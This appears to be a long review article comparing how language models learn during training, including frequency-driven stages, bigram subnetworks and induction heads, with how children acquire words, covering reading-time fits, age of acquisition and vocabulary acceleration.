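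The jumps recurred across runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The runs used the text in different orders, so no particular batch can explain a sudden change that they all share. Chang and colleagues conclude that some kinds of learning become possible only once the model has reached a certain state, but they have not identified which abilities depend on which.

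Agreement between runs also varied over training, though it was high throughout, with correlations above 0.95 after step 1,000. It was highest when the models' predictions were closest to word frequency, fell to a low as they approached 5-gram predictions, and then rose for the rest of training.

### The same stages in three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the stages depend on a network's design. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints. Some came from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, the PolyPythias reruns, and an open replication of GPT-2 in two sizes. The rest came from their own parallel runs of Pythia-style transformers, Mamba and RWKV, with six runs per design, each using a different random seed.

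The test items were single words from about 78,000 web sentences that did not occur in the models' training text. For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression to the log-probabilities that the model gave these words:

log P_model(word) ≈ a · log P_unigram(word) + b · log P_5-gram(word) + c · similarity + constant

The similarity term measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. A separate program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word occurs. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the preceding words. "Soup" should score higher after "The chef tasted the" than after "The pilot landed the". The three quantities are correlated, since a frequent word tends to have a high 5-gram probability. The regression estimates what each one adds when the other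 two stay the same, and puts all three on a common scale so that a, b and c are comparable.

Every model went through the same three phases:

- **Phase 1.** The weight on word frequency, a, climbs from about zero to its peak. The weight on similarity rises with it. The 5-gram weight does not rise, and even dips slightly below zero.
- **Phase 2.** The frequency weight falls and the 5-gram weight rises sharply.
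- **Phase 3.** The weights change more and more slowly and begin to settle.

When the frequency weight peaked, the regression explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then fell, but after the very first steps of training it never dropped below half, even in the largest models. It hardly changed on a second set of sentences, or when the n-gram counts came from text other than the model's training data.

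By the end of training, large models relied less on frequency and more on 5-grams than small models did, and the three simple quantities explained less of the large models' behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to learn much beyond short sequences. The larger models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during phase 3, when their predictions were moving furthest from the simple statistics.

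The timing of the phases is harder to explain. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later than the smaller. The amount of text does not account for the timing either. If it did, the models trained on half a million tokens per step would have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia, which processes two million per step, but they generally reached each phase in fewer steps. This makes it hard to convert a stage of training into a number of words that a child might hear.

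From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of the 18 parallel runs correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across designs. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that next-word prediction shapes the phases more than the network does, and that any system trained on it may have to pass through them. However, any two predictors that follow word frequency will agree closely, which makes the correlation less striking. Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs also agreed most while they were following word frequency. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with 130 and 169 million weights, and their training stopped after about 2 billion tokens. The evidence for a shared path therefore covers only early training, and tests on ordinary web sentences may not reveal whether some designs would generalize differently to unusual ones.

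### What happens inside the network

When a model moves past the bigram stage, it might discard what it learned or build on it. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the part of a transformer that makes bigram predictions. They held the model's weights fixed and trained a switch for each weight that either kept it or set it to zero, aiming to match bigram probabilities while keeping as few weights as possible.

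In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors, produced surprisals that correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the full model. In models of every size tested, increasing the subnetwork beyond about 10 million weights brought little further gain. The largest share of the subnetwork's weights was in the feed-forward part of the first layer. This part processes each position separately, so it has access to the current token, which is what a bigram prediction needs.

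The subnetwork persists after bigrams stop dominating the model's output. In Pythia 1B, it matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model had been closest to them. It then became slightly harder to extract, perhaps because some of its weights were also being used for other functions. For a subnetwork of half a million weights, the correlation was 0.95 at step 4,000 and 0.92 at the end of training.

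Finding a bigram subnetwork does not prove that the model uses it, since training the switches might produce a bigram predictor from almost any network. Chang and Bergen found fairly good ones even in networks with random weights, particularly when they supplied a trained model's token vectors. They got better evidence by disabling the bigram subnetwork in a trained model, which then produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. A trained model's more sophisticated predictions therefore still depend on the weights that supply its bigram predictions.

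Another mechanism, the induction head, forms later. It is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the same passage and predicts whatever followed it there. If a story has mentioned "Captain Orlov", an induction head makes "Orlov" likely after the next "Captain", even if the name never occurred in training. It does for the current passage roughly what a bigram table does for the whole training text. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which such heads appeared only after the model had learned the n-grams of its training text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in a simplified task that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time. Induction heads would account for the second fall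 in loss on Belrose and colleagues' artificial text, although that study did not test for them directly.

### Does a match with n-grams show a shortcut?

A high correlation between a model's probabilities and n-gram probabilities at one checkpoint doesn't show that the model relies on a shortcut. N-gram statistics reflect real regularities. For example, "the" is a common word, and people go to bed more often in the evening than in the morning. A perfect predictor would take account of both facts, so its probabilities would also correlate with n-gram probabilities. Better evidence would be that the model gives frequency too much weight or makes the specific mistakes that relying on frequency would cause.

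Evidence from early training supports the claim that models rely on word frequency. Chang and Bergen point out that if the models' predictions resembled word frequencies only because real text does too, we wouldn't expect them to approach the unigram distribution and then move away from it. On the rare word "lollipop", the model temporarily did worse than random guessing, which is the kind of error that relying on frequency would produce.

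Grammar tests show more such mistakes. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tested a unigram predictor, which uses only word frequency, on minimal pairs. The predictor scored 100% on seven grammatical phenomena and 0% on eight others, where the ungrammatical sentence always has the more frequent words. On at least three of those eight, a very small GPT-2 also began at 0% and improved only later in training. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence.

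The evidence that models rely too much on word frequency is weaker for fully trained models. Michaelov and colleagues found that frequency kept a positive weight late in training, even in a regression that controlled for 5-gram probability, and they conclude that models still predict frequent words too often. But 5-gram estimates are unreliable for rare sequences, and a model that predicts well would compensate by relying partly on frequency. The regression could therefore give frequency a positive weight even if the model used it exactly as much as it should. The weight does shrink as models train longer and get larger, which suggests some overuse, since better predictors evidently need frequency less.

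Michaelov and colleagues also cite studies in which larger and longer-trained models continued to predict common word sequences, sometimes even more strongly, where the context made them wrong. In the nurse example, such a model would still predict "evening". These errors show that a trained model relies on a shortcut, but only for the kinds of sentence that the researchers tested.

### Which checkpoints best predict human reading?

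People also seem to predict words as they read, since they spend longer on less predictable ones. Researchers can therefore test which checkpoint's surprisals best match human reading times. The readers in these studies are mostly adults, so the results concern how skilled readers process words, not how children learn them.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight sizes of Pythia on English reading times from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. They measured how much adding Pythia's surprisals to a statistical model improved its fit to the reading times. For most sizes, the improvement was greatest at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and then declined. By the end of training, larger models' surprisals predicted reading times worse than smaller models' did. Oh and Schuler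 suggest that after training on so much text, the models become better than people at predicting rare nouns and adjectives, and so underestimate how long people take to read them.

Step 1,000 is also about where Pythia's predictions are closest to bigram and trigram probabilities. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue that this is not a coincidence. They compared three model families with two sets of English eye-tracking data and found that surprisals from the checkpoints most similar to n-gram predictors correlated best with reading times. Across the Pythia checkpoints, the correlation between similarity to bigrams and fit to the time readers first spent on a word was 0.99 in one dataset and 0.97 in the other. Plain unigram and bigram counts also correlated better with reading times than counts of longer sequences did.

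Michaelov and Levy explain this by the speed of reading. The eye usually stays on a word for less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement well before that time is up. That leaves little time to combine a word with everything before it, so quick associations between neighbouring words may guide the eyes. They do not claim that people understand sentences this way, and they note that better language models do better on some other measures of human language processing.

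These comparisons leave some doubt about the role of frequency. Michaelov and Levy used simple correlations that did not control for word length or frequency. Oh and Schuler controlled for length but not frequency, and they acknowledge that including frequency might move the peak.

The newest study includes both, and its results are mixed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, trained Pythia-style models of five sizes on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested 40 checkpoints of each against three sets of eye-tracking data. For total reading time, their largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, did as follows:

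| What people read | Best checkpoint | Loss of fit from there to the end | Fall in correlation with trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 13.5 billion tokens | 3% | 0.19 |
| News reports | 2.5 billion tokens | 24% | 0.19 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 0.17 billion tokens | 85% | 0.32 |

Early checkpoints of this model matched readers best on the news and encyclopedia passages, as in English. On the novel, the fit rose and then stayed high, and the largest model did best. The n-gram explanation does not account for this difference, because the model moved equally far from trigram predictions in the novel and in the news reports, but its fit to readers fell far more on the news.

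The novel was the only story among the three, so the type of text might matter. But one of Michaelov and Levy's English datasets also came from people reading a novel, and on that dataset the checkpoints most similar to n-grams did best. The Chinese n-gram counts may also explain the result, because they came from Wikipedia, which may be a poor guide to the word sequences in a detective story. Zhu and colleagues could not separate these explanations with their data.

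## Do models and children learn the same words first?

A model that begins by predicting words according to their frequency should learn frequent words first, and the four models that Chang and Bergen trained did. The words that all four learned earliest include "the", "of", "to" and "was", and the last include "giraffe", "popsicle" and "yum". Children start with words like "mommy", "ball", "woof" and "yum". They learn "if" late, although it is among the most frequent tenth of the words they hear.

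### Five properties that make a word early or late

To explain such differences, Chang and Bergen tested whether five properties of a word predicted when a learner would acquire it: its frequency, the average length of the sentences it appears in, its number of letters, its concreteness and its word class. Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2016) had used these properties in *From uh-oh to tomorrow* to predict children's learning in seven languages. People rated concreteness on a five-point scale from abstract to concrete.

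Two of the four models, an LSTM and GPT-2, were one-directional, and the other two, a second LSTM and BERT, were bidirectional. For each model, Chang and Bergen fitted a regression to the ages of acquisition of the 611 words. They fitted the same regression to children's ages of acquisition from Wordbank. It estimates the effect of each property when the other four stay the same:

| Property of the word | Children | Models |
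|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier in all four |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later in all except the one-directional LSTM |
| More letters | Later | Earlier in all four |
| More concrete | Earlier | No reliable effect in any |
| Word class | Nouns early, function words last | LSTM and GPT-2: nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives. Bidirectional models: no reliable effect |

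"The" and "of" were among the first words the models learned because they are so common. But the LSTM and GPT-2 learned them later than we would expect for words of that frequency, as the last row shows.

In the regressions, the five properties together explained 92% to 95% of the variation in the models' ages of acquisition, but only 43% of the variation in children's. Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% in the models and about 1% in children.

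### Frequency matters more to children than 1% suggests

Goodman, Dale and Li (2008), in *Does frequency count?*, compared how often parents used 562 words with the age at which children began to say them. Across all the words, children said the more frequent ones later. Within a word class, they said the more frequent ones earlier. Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Word | Times heard per month | Age at which half of children say it |
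|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 400 | 14 months |
| "spoon" | 100 | 19 months |
| "zebra" | 10 | 25 months |
| "the" | 20,000 | 28 months |
| "if" | 2,000 | 32 months |

The more frequent words are learned earlier within each class, both among the three nouns and between the two function words. But the function words are learned last, even though they are the most frequent of the five. An analysis that pools all the words therefore finds little or no benefit from frequency.

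Larger studies confirm that hearing a word more often helps children learn it. Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, analysed parents' reports on more than 32,000 children learning ten languages. Frequency and concreteness were the strongest predictors of how early children learned nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words followed a different pattern, with children learning them earlier if they were short or appeared in short sentences. For 225 Spanish nouns, Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, found a rank correlation of −0.59 between frequency in speech to children and age of acquisition.

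Even so, frequency and word length together explained only 37.5% of the variation for those Spanish nouns, far less than for models. Frank also notes that frequency accounts for only a modest part of how much words vary in difficulty for children.

Part of the remaining gap comes from measurement. Chang and Bergen counted each word's frequency in the models' training text. Nobody has such a record for the children in Wordbank, so researchers estimate what they heard from recordings of other families. Portillo López's estimates rest on about 136,000 words addressed to seven children, in which the typical noun occurred ten times. Errors in these counts make frequency look less important than it is.

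Surprisal, the measure of learning in models, also favours frequent words. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) objects that surprisal is almost exactly what training reduces. Common words count for far more in the training loss than rare ones. Even a fluent speaker who knows the word "dog" well can find it surprising in a particular sentence.

### What text alone can explain

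Chang and Bergen's main argument rests on effects that appear in children but not in models, such as the early learning of concrete words. If children learned concrete words early only because those words occur in contexts that make them easy to predict, a model trained on text should learn them early too. None of the models did, so Chang and Bergen conclude that the statistics of text cannot explain the effect, and that children's experience of seeing and handling things probably does.

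English-speaking children learn nouns before verbs, while the LSTM and GPT-2 learned verbs before equally frequent nouns. Children's early nouns often name objects they can see, and some researchers have proposed that children are born with a tendency to learn names for objects before names for relations. Nouns also often come at the end of an English sentence, where they may be easier to notice. We cannot tell from the comparison with models which of these explanations is correct. Children may not learn nouns first in every language, since some studies have found that children learning Korean or Mandarin acquire verbs earlier than nouns.

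The contrast in how word length affects learning probably has more to do with pronunciation. In the ten-language study, Braginsky and colleagues found that length strongly predicted which words children said but only weakly predicted which words they understood. Models don't have to pronounce words, and these models received each word as a single token, with no information about its spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest that the models learned longer words earlier because short words tend to have more meanings, but they did not test this.

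Sentence length had the same effect on children and on three of the models. This shows that the text alone could make words from long sentences hard to learn, but children may find them hard for a different reason, such as failing to remember the whole of a long sentence.

Another assumption in the argument is that the models' text offered the same clues as the speech children hear. The models trained on books and Wikipedia articles, whose sentences averaged 15.1 tokens, compared with 4.5 in the CHILDES speech to children. The log frequencies of the test words in the two collections correlated at only 0.78. Among the last words the models learned were "kitty", "bib" and "yum", which are more typical of speech to young children than of encyclopedias.

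Chang and Bergen used separate frequencies and sentence lengths for the two kinds of learner, which removes some of this difference, but many other clues remain. A parent might say "Get the ball", "Where's the ball?" and "Ball!" within a minute, and this repetition could make a concrete word easy to learn from text alone. Braginsky and colleagues found that children tend to learn a word earlier if it often occurs on its own or at the end of a sentence. Chang and Bergen's regression included neither property. Their results show that the statistics of books and encyclopedias do not favour concrete words. Researchers have to train models on speech to children to find out whether its statistics do.

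### Training on text closer to what children hear

Ficarra and colleagues did this in the study that compared nine measures of word knowledge. They trained GPT-2 models on three collections of text:

- 29 million tokens from CHILDES
- the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, which combines CHILDES with children's stories, adult conversation, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles
- about 600 million words from books, Wikipedia and subtitles

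They trained three models on each collection, with different random seeds, and compared the order in which the models learned words with the order in Wordbank. Across all nine measures and all three collections, no correlation was stronger than 0.31 in either direction, so each accounted for less than 10% of the variation in children's ages of acquisition. The strongest positive correlations came from the models trained on the BabyLM mixture, not from those trained only on CHILDES.

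Even when trained on speech to children, the models tended to learn abstract words before concrete ones, which strengthens Chang and Bergen's case. This order probably reflects frequency, since concrete words tend to be rarer. For the models trained on the largest collection, frequency alone explained 61.4% of the variation under ordinary surprisal, and adding the other four properties, including concreteness, raised this only to 61.6%.

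The pattern for children is nearly the reverse, with concreteness alone explaining 26% of the variation in their ages of acquisition and frequency less than 1%. All five properties together explained 42%, which fell to 36% when Ficarra and colleagues left frequency out. Frequency therefore does help predict when children learn words, once the analysis accounts for word class and concreteness.

Under ordinary surprisal, one model's first words included "not", "do" and "you", and its last included "toy", "cow", "egg" and "yes". One of the other measures compares the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model in contexts where the word does not belong. It gave a more childlike list, with "truck", "block" and "rock" among the first ten words. But it also put "apple" among the last ten, and the five properties together explained only 3% of the measure's variation, so the resemblance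 to children may be a coincidence.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about speech to children. CHILDES was by far the smallest collection, so the study can't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount. Under strict criteria, as many as half of the words never settled in the models trained on it. Ficarra and colleagues also tested every model on passages from the BabyLM collection, which kept the test the same for all but required the CHILDES models to predict words in kinds of writing absent from their training data.

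### Can a model improve predictions about children?

A model could still be useful if it captured something about a word's difficulty that frequency misses. In 2023 Portelance and colleagues reported that the surprisals of words in LSTMs trained on speech to children correlated with the ages at which children learn those words. But frequent words also tend to have low surprisal, so the correlation could arise even if surprisal added nothing beyond frequency.

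Portillo López checked for this with three finished models, trained mostly on adult text. He measured the surprisal of each Spanish noun both in a fixed sentence ("Mom picked up the ...") and in real sentences that adults had said to children. Children tended to learn nouns with higher surprisal later, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. After he accounted for word frequency and length, each of the six surprisal measures explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in when children learned the nouns, and none of these gains was statistically reliable.

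Models trained on speech that children hear have done no better at predicting when children learn words. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used transcripts from cameras that children in 20 English-speaking families wore at home. They trained models on each family's speech, on all the families' speech together and on CHILDES. They then predicted each word's age of acquisition using its concreteness, its word class and either its frequency or the models' average surprisal for it. Predictions using surprisal were never more accurate than those using frequency.

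Both of these studies used surprisals from fully trained models. Feng and Frank (2026) tested learning order most directly, in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They added the order in which small GPT-2 models had learned words to a regression that predicted children's ages of acquisition from frequency, concreteness and word class. By a criterion they had set in advance, this did not improve the predictions.

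Feng and Frank also studied 20 individual children, using 65 vocabulary reports. A model trained on the speech in a child's own home was slightly better at separating the words the child said from those the child didn't. A predictor using only word frequency did slightly better still, and the model's advantage disappeared once they accounted for frequency.

These models were trained on very little text. The full set of home transcripts in the later study contains about 4.7 million words, which a child in a talkative household might hear in five months. Better-trained models might learn more than word frequency. So far, though, word counts have predicted children's vocabulary at least as well as the models have, and counting words takes far less effort than training a model.

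### "The" and "a"

The studies discussed so far compare a model's probabilities with parents' reports. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how a model uses the articles "the", "a" and "an" in text it produces with how children use them in speech.

Wherever a sentence needs an article, a speaker can use a definite one, use an indefinite one or leave it out, as in "I want bottle". La Fiandra and colleagues calculated the share of each in samples of speech from four children in CHILDES. The samples began when the children were 18 to 22 months old, and one child was recorded until 40 months. The only model they tested was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights. At each of 15 checkpoints, from step 128 to the end of training, they had it continue the same 100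 lines of a parent's speech by up to 20 tokens each.

The three shares always add up to 100%, so a triangle can show them as a single point. The corners represent learners who always omit the article, always use "the", or always use "a" or "an". The closer a point is to a corner, the larger the share it represents. A child who omits 60% of articles, uses "a" for 30% and "the" for 10% would be nearest the omission corner, and closer to the "a" corner than to the "the" corner. A speaker who never omits an article and uses both kinds equally would be halfway along the side between the "a" and "the" corners. A line joining the points from successive samples shows the learner's path.

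La Fiandra and colleagues assume that children start out omitting every article, before their first words. In the earliest samples, the children used "a" more than "the". As they grew older, they omitted fewer articles and moved towards an even split between the two, close to their parents' usage. The model never omitted an article. It began by using only "the", then moved towards a mix of both and also finished near an even split.

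Frequency may explain why the model starts with "the", which is about twice as common in English as "a" and "an" together. La Fiandra and colleagues suggest that the meaning of "the" makes it harder for children. To use "the ball" properly, a speaker has to judge whether the listener will know which ball it is.

In one experiment, infants watched two people with two identical balls, one of which was hidden from the second person. When the second person asked for "the ball", 19-month-olds expected the first to hand over the one that both could see, while 14-month-olds accepted either ball. This result fits the proposed order, but it doesn't fit the timing especially well. The children in the CHILDES samples were already 18 to 22 months old when they favoured "a", so many of them could probably understand the distinction. They may have needed longer to use it in their own speech.

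Evidence about children is also divided. In some experiments, children have overused "the" where adults would say "a". But recordings of everyday speech suggest that children start using "the" much as adults do between 18 months and two years of age. La Fiandra and colleagues think the experimental tasks may encourage children to say "the".

The model's starting point is even harder to interpret. At step 128, it answered "okay here you go" with "and the, and the the the", and kept repeating "the" until it reached the limit. Other responses were similar loops. La Fiandra and colleagues counted every "the" in them as a definite article, although the model used none of them correctly. A child who says "want bottle" has learned a noun and left out its article, but the model produced no nouns that needed an article, so it had no opportunity to omit one.

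The way the text was generated also exaggerates the preference. La Fiandra and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a model at an early checkpoint gives "the" a probability of 5% and "a" a probability of 3% at every position. Greedy decoding would produce "the" every time, and the model would appear at the far corner of the triangle. If each token were drawn at random according to its probability, "a" would make up three-eighths of the articles. At step 128, Pythia's predictions depend mostly on word frequency and the previous word, so a similarly small difference in probability could well account for the result.

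La Fiandra and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding may have amplified the preference for "the", and that one small model and four children are a narrow basis for general claims. They did not examine the model's probabilities. A fairer comparison would find places where a parent said "the" or "a" before a noun and track the probability the model gives each article there across the checkpoints. This would show whether the model learns to use "the" earlier than "a" or only repeats the most common word in its training data.

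## Does learning speed up with experience?

Children add words slowly at first and then faster, often with a vocabulary spurt in the second year. They might speed up because they have heard more language by then, or because they learn more each time they hear a word as they get older. In an August 2026 comparison of children with small GPT-2 models, Frank concludes that children do learn more from each hearing as they grow, and that language models don't. There is good evidence that children get better at learning words, but how much they differ from models in this depends heavily on the measures used.

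### A spurt without faster learning

Frank builds on an older idea, the accumulator model. Each time a child hears a word, the count for that word goes up, and the child knows the word once the count reaches a threshold, which is higher for harder words.

Vocabulary growth can speed up even if a child progresses toward learning each word at a constant rate, as McMurray showed in 2007. Suppose that a child makes 1,000 units of progress on every word every three months, and that five words need 1,000 units, 20 need 2,000 and 60 need 3,000. The child learns five words in the first three months, 20 in the next three and 60 in the three after that. Growth speeds up because few words are very easy and many more are harder.

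A rising word count therefore can't show whether the drops get bigger. Frank instead models the chance that a particular child says a particular word, and how this chance changes with age:

P(child says word) = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Here θ is the child's ability and δ is the difficulty of the word. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Ability grows with age t, in months:

θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log(365)

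The term ξ is the child's basic efficiency at learning, 18 months is a reference age, and 365 is the estimated number of waking hours in a month. The acceleration is in κ (kappa). It is easiest to understand through the odds, the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't:

P / (1 − P) is proportional to t^κ

The model assumes that children hear about the same amount of language each month, so it uses age as a measure of experience. If κ is 1, doubling experience doubles the odds, and every hearing counts equally. If κ is greater than 1, later hearings count more than earlier ones.

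If a child has a 1% chance of saying a word at 12 months, the odds are 1 to 99. If κ is 1, the odds double by 24 months and the chance rises to about 2%. If κ is 11, the odds grow 2^11 (2,048) times and the chance rises to about 95%. Taken literally, a κ of 11 means a month of experience at age two adds about 1,000 times as much evidence as a month at age one.

### Acceleration in children

Frank fitted this model to parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children said between 8 and 36 months. He included only children with at least three reports, because a single report can't show whether a child has always learned efficiently or started slowly and sped up.

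| Learners | Number of children | κ from the accumulator model | κ from the curves used for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English, first dataset | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English, second dataset | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English, third dataset | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 models | – | – | 1.2 |

The estimates barely changed when he used only words of medium difficulty, or only the easier or harder half of the list. The model fitted far worse when he fixed κ at 1 and assumed no differences between children. It then predicted that the age at which half of children say a word ranges from 5 months to 21 years, depending on the word, whereas the accelerating model predicted a range of 14 to 35 months.

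Acceleration also helped predict reports the model had not used. For 371 Norwegian children with at least six reports, Frank predicted a later report from the ones before it. With five earlier reports, the version with acceleration predicted better for 92% of the children than the version with κ fixed at 1. But giving each child a separate κ did not improve on a shared one, so these reports are too sparse to estimate how fast a particular child is accelerating.

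He then estimated how many times a child has heard each word by the age at which half of children say it. Within each class of words, the later children start saying a word, the fewer times they have heard it by then. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

### No acceleration in GPT-2

For the comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on speech from CHILDES, including what the children themselves said. He measured their surprisal on 609 checklist words and fitted S-shaped curves, as Chang and Bergen had done. A model has no yes-or-no record of the words it says, so κ here describes how much of the eventual fall in surprisal is complete:

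share complete / share remaining is proportional to (amount of training text)^κ

If κ is 1, a word that is half learned after 1 million words of text will be two-thirds learned after 2 million and 80% learned after 4 million. If κ were 11, it would be more than 99.9% learned after 2 million.

Within a training run on 24 million words, the values clustered around 1. Because each run made 20 passes over the same text, Frank also trained 180 separate models, using ten random seeds at each of 18 dataset sizes from half a million to 24 million words. He compared the models at their best checkpoints and again found no acceleration. The curves Chang and Bergen published for GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs gave similar values, so the result isn't specific to GPT-2 or to child-directed speech.

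### The return on more data

Another way to compare the learners is to ask how much of what remains to be learned they gain from additional experience. For language models, a scaling law describes how the loss falls as the amount of training text grows:

L = E + B / D^β

L is the loss, here the average surprisal on the checklist words, and D is the number of words of training text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of text would remove, because the preceding words don't always determine the next one. The rest, B / D^β, is avoidable. B and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results.

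Suppose that β is 0.3 and the avoidable loss is 5 bits after 1 million words. Doubling the text multiplies the avoidable loss by 2^−0.3, or 0.81, so it removes 19%:

| Training text | Avoidable loss | Removed by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 5.0 bits | 0.9 bits (19%) |
| 4 million words | 3.3 bits | 0.6 bits (19%) |
| 16 million words | 2.2 bits | 0.4 bits (19%) |

Each doubling of the number of words removes the same proportion of the avoidable loss, whether it comes early or late. Each added word still helps much less later on, because the doubling in the first row takes 1 million more words and the doubling in the last row takes 16 million. Frank's models followed this law almost exactly, with a β of 0.32, so each doubling removed about 20% of the avoidable loss.

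For children, he calculated a similar loss from the chance that the child says each word. It reaches zero when the child says every word on the list. Children's proportional return rises with experience, but part of this rise comes from the formula. For a single word, the return is:

κ × (1 − P) / (−log P)

As P goes from 1% to 95%, the return rises from 0.21 to 0.97 even if κ is 1. With a κ of 11, it rises from 2.4 to 10.7. Frank points out that the return can't exceed 1 without acceleration, so the evidence for acceleration is how far children's returns exceed 1. Those returns are calculated from the fitted κ, so this comparison isn't independent of the first.

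### Does κ mean the same thing for both learners?

Parents' reports of vocabulary partly reflect how well children can speak, so better pronunciation would appear as faster learning in the accumulator model. Frank therefore calls for direct measures of vocabulary. A language model's surprisal is not affected by anything comparable to pronunciation.

The two scores also differ in that surprisal is graded, while a parent either ticks a word or leaves it blank. If a learner's knowledge of "spoon" grows with a κ of 1 and is half complete after 1 million words of experience, it rises from 41% to 58% between 0.7 million and 1.4 million words. If the learner says the word only when its knowledge passes 50%, a checklist will record a change from never saying the word to always saying it, and the estimated κ will be very high. Accuracy on minimal pairs can jump for the same reason.

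Frank partly addressed the difference by fitting the same type of curve to both learners (last column of the first table). The children's values stayed far above the models'. Correcting for averaging over children brought their values back to between 10 and 14. But only the fitting method is the same, and the children's data are still yes-or-no answers.

Treating κ = 1 as the prediction for steady learning has a related problem. By the formula, a word that a child has a 10% chance of saying at 12 months would need 81 times as much experience to reach 90%, which the child would have at age 81. If a word instead required a fixed amount of experience, gained at a steady rate, the child would go from barely starting to learn it to knowing it much sooner. The children's data rule out steady learning combined with a very gradual change from not saying a word to saying it, but a sharper threshold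 could account for some of the high κ without any acceleration.

The estimated number of hearings is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how sharp the threshold is. If every word required the same number of hearings and each hearing contributed equally, a word that children hear a tenth as often should take ten times as long to learn. Rare nouns don't take nearly that long. The pattern is much weaker for other words: the age at which children say a word explains 38% of the variation in hearings among nouns, but only 3% to 13% among verbs, descriptive words and function words. The checklist may also exaggerate the pattern, since it leaves out most rare words that toddlers don't learn. "Zebra" is rare, but it has a clear meaning and appears in picture books, so children may need few hearings to learn it at any age.

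The models' κ also depends on how researchers measure word learning. Frank calculated it only from surprisal, and Ficarra and colleagues stress that researchers have not agreed on a measure of word learning in language models.

### Why children might speed up

Acceleration could help explain how children learn from so little language. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Frank calling GPT-2 trained on 30 million words "a nonsense generator", though toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million. A framework described in *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, attributes children's advantage to how they learn rather than how much they hear. Neither source explains what makes later learning more efficient.

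An increase in what children hear is unlikely to be the main cause. In four sets of recordings, Frank found that the number of words per hour barely changed with age. But babies stay awake longer as they grow, and in *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) assume that children hear speech for two hours a day in the early months and eight by 14 months. If those hours rose steadily, a child's total experience would roughly triple between 12 and 24 months, instead of doubling as it would with constant daily hours. With equal drops, the word that started at a 1% chance would reach only 3%.

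Parents don't typically adjust their speech closely to what the child can understand, and ordering a model's training text by difficulty has not improved its performance. Richer conversations between parents and older children might still matter.

Maturation is a more plausible cause. As children's memory improves, they may remember each hearing of a word for longer. They also come to recognize familiar words faster, which could leave them more time to work out an unfamiliar word in the same sentence. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* found that children who recognize words faster overall tend to gain vocabulary faster. However, growth in recognition skill was not specifically associated with growth in vocabulary, though we might expect it to be if faster recognition drove the acceleration. Some other difference between children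 may explain both their faster recognition and their faster vocabulary growth.

Children could also be learning to learn, using the language they already know to work out more. A child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess which object the new word names. Grammar helps too, since "She's whisking it" suggests that whisking is an action. A child who has noticed that objects of the same shape usually share a name can correctly apply a new noun to other objects after a single example.

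Knowing more words may not be enough to speed up learning. In 2009 Mitchell and McMurray modified an accumulator model so that words learned earlier made later ones easier. Frank explains that this changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth, but could not create acceleration unless the spread of word difficulties already produced it. Children would probably also have to acquire better methods of inference. Frank's data can't separate this improvement from maturation, because both advance with age and his evidence comes from fitting a statistical model, not from an experiment that changes one without the other.

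### Could a language model learn to learn?

The closest counterpart in a language model may be in-context learning, in which a model uses information from the current passage while its weights stay the same. If a story explains that an ibex is a wild goat with curved horns, a capable model can use "ibex" sensibly in the next paragraph. The model acquires this ability during training and can then get more out of new text, much like a child who has learned how to learn.

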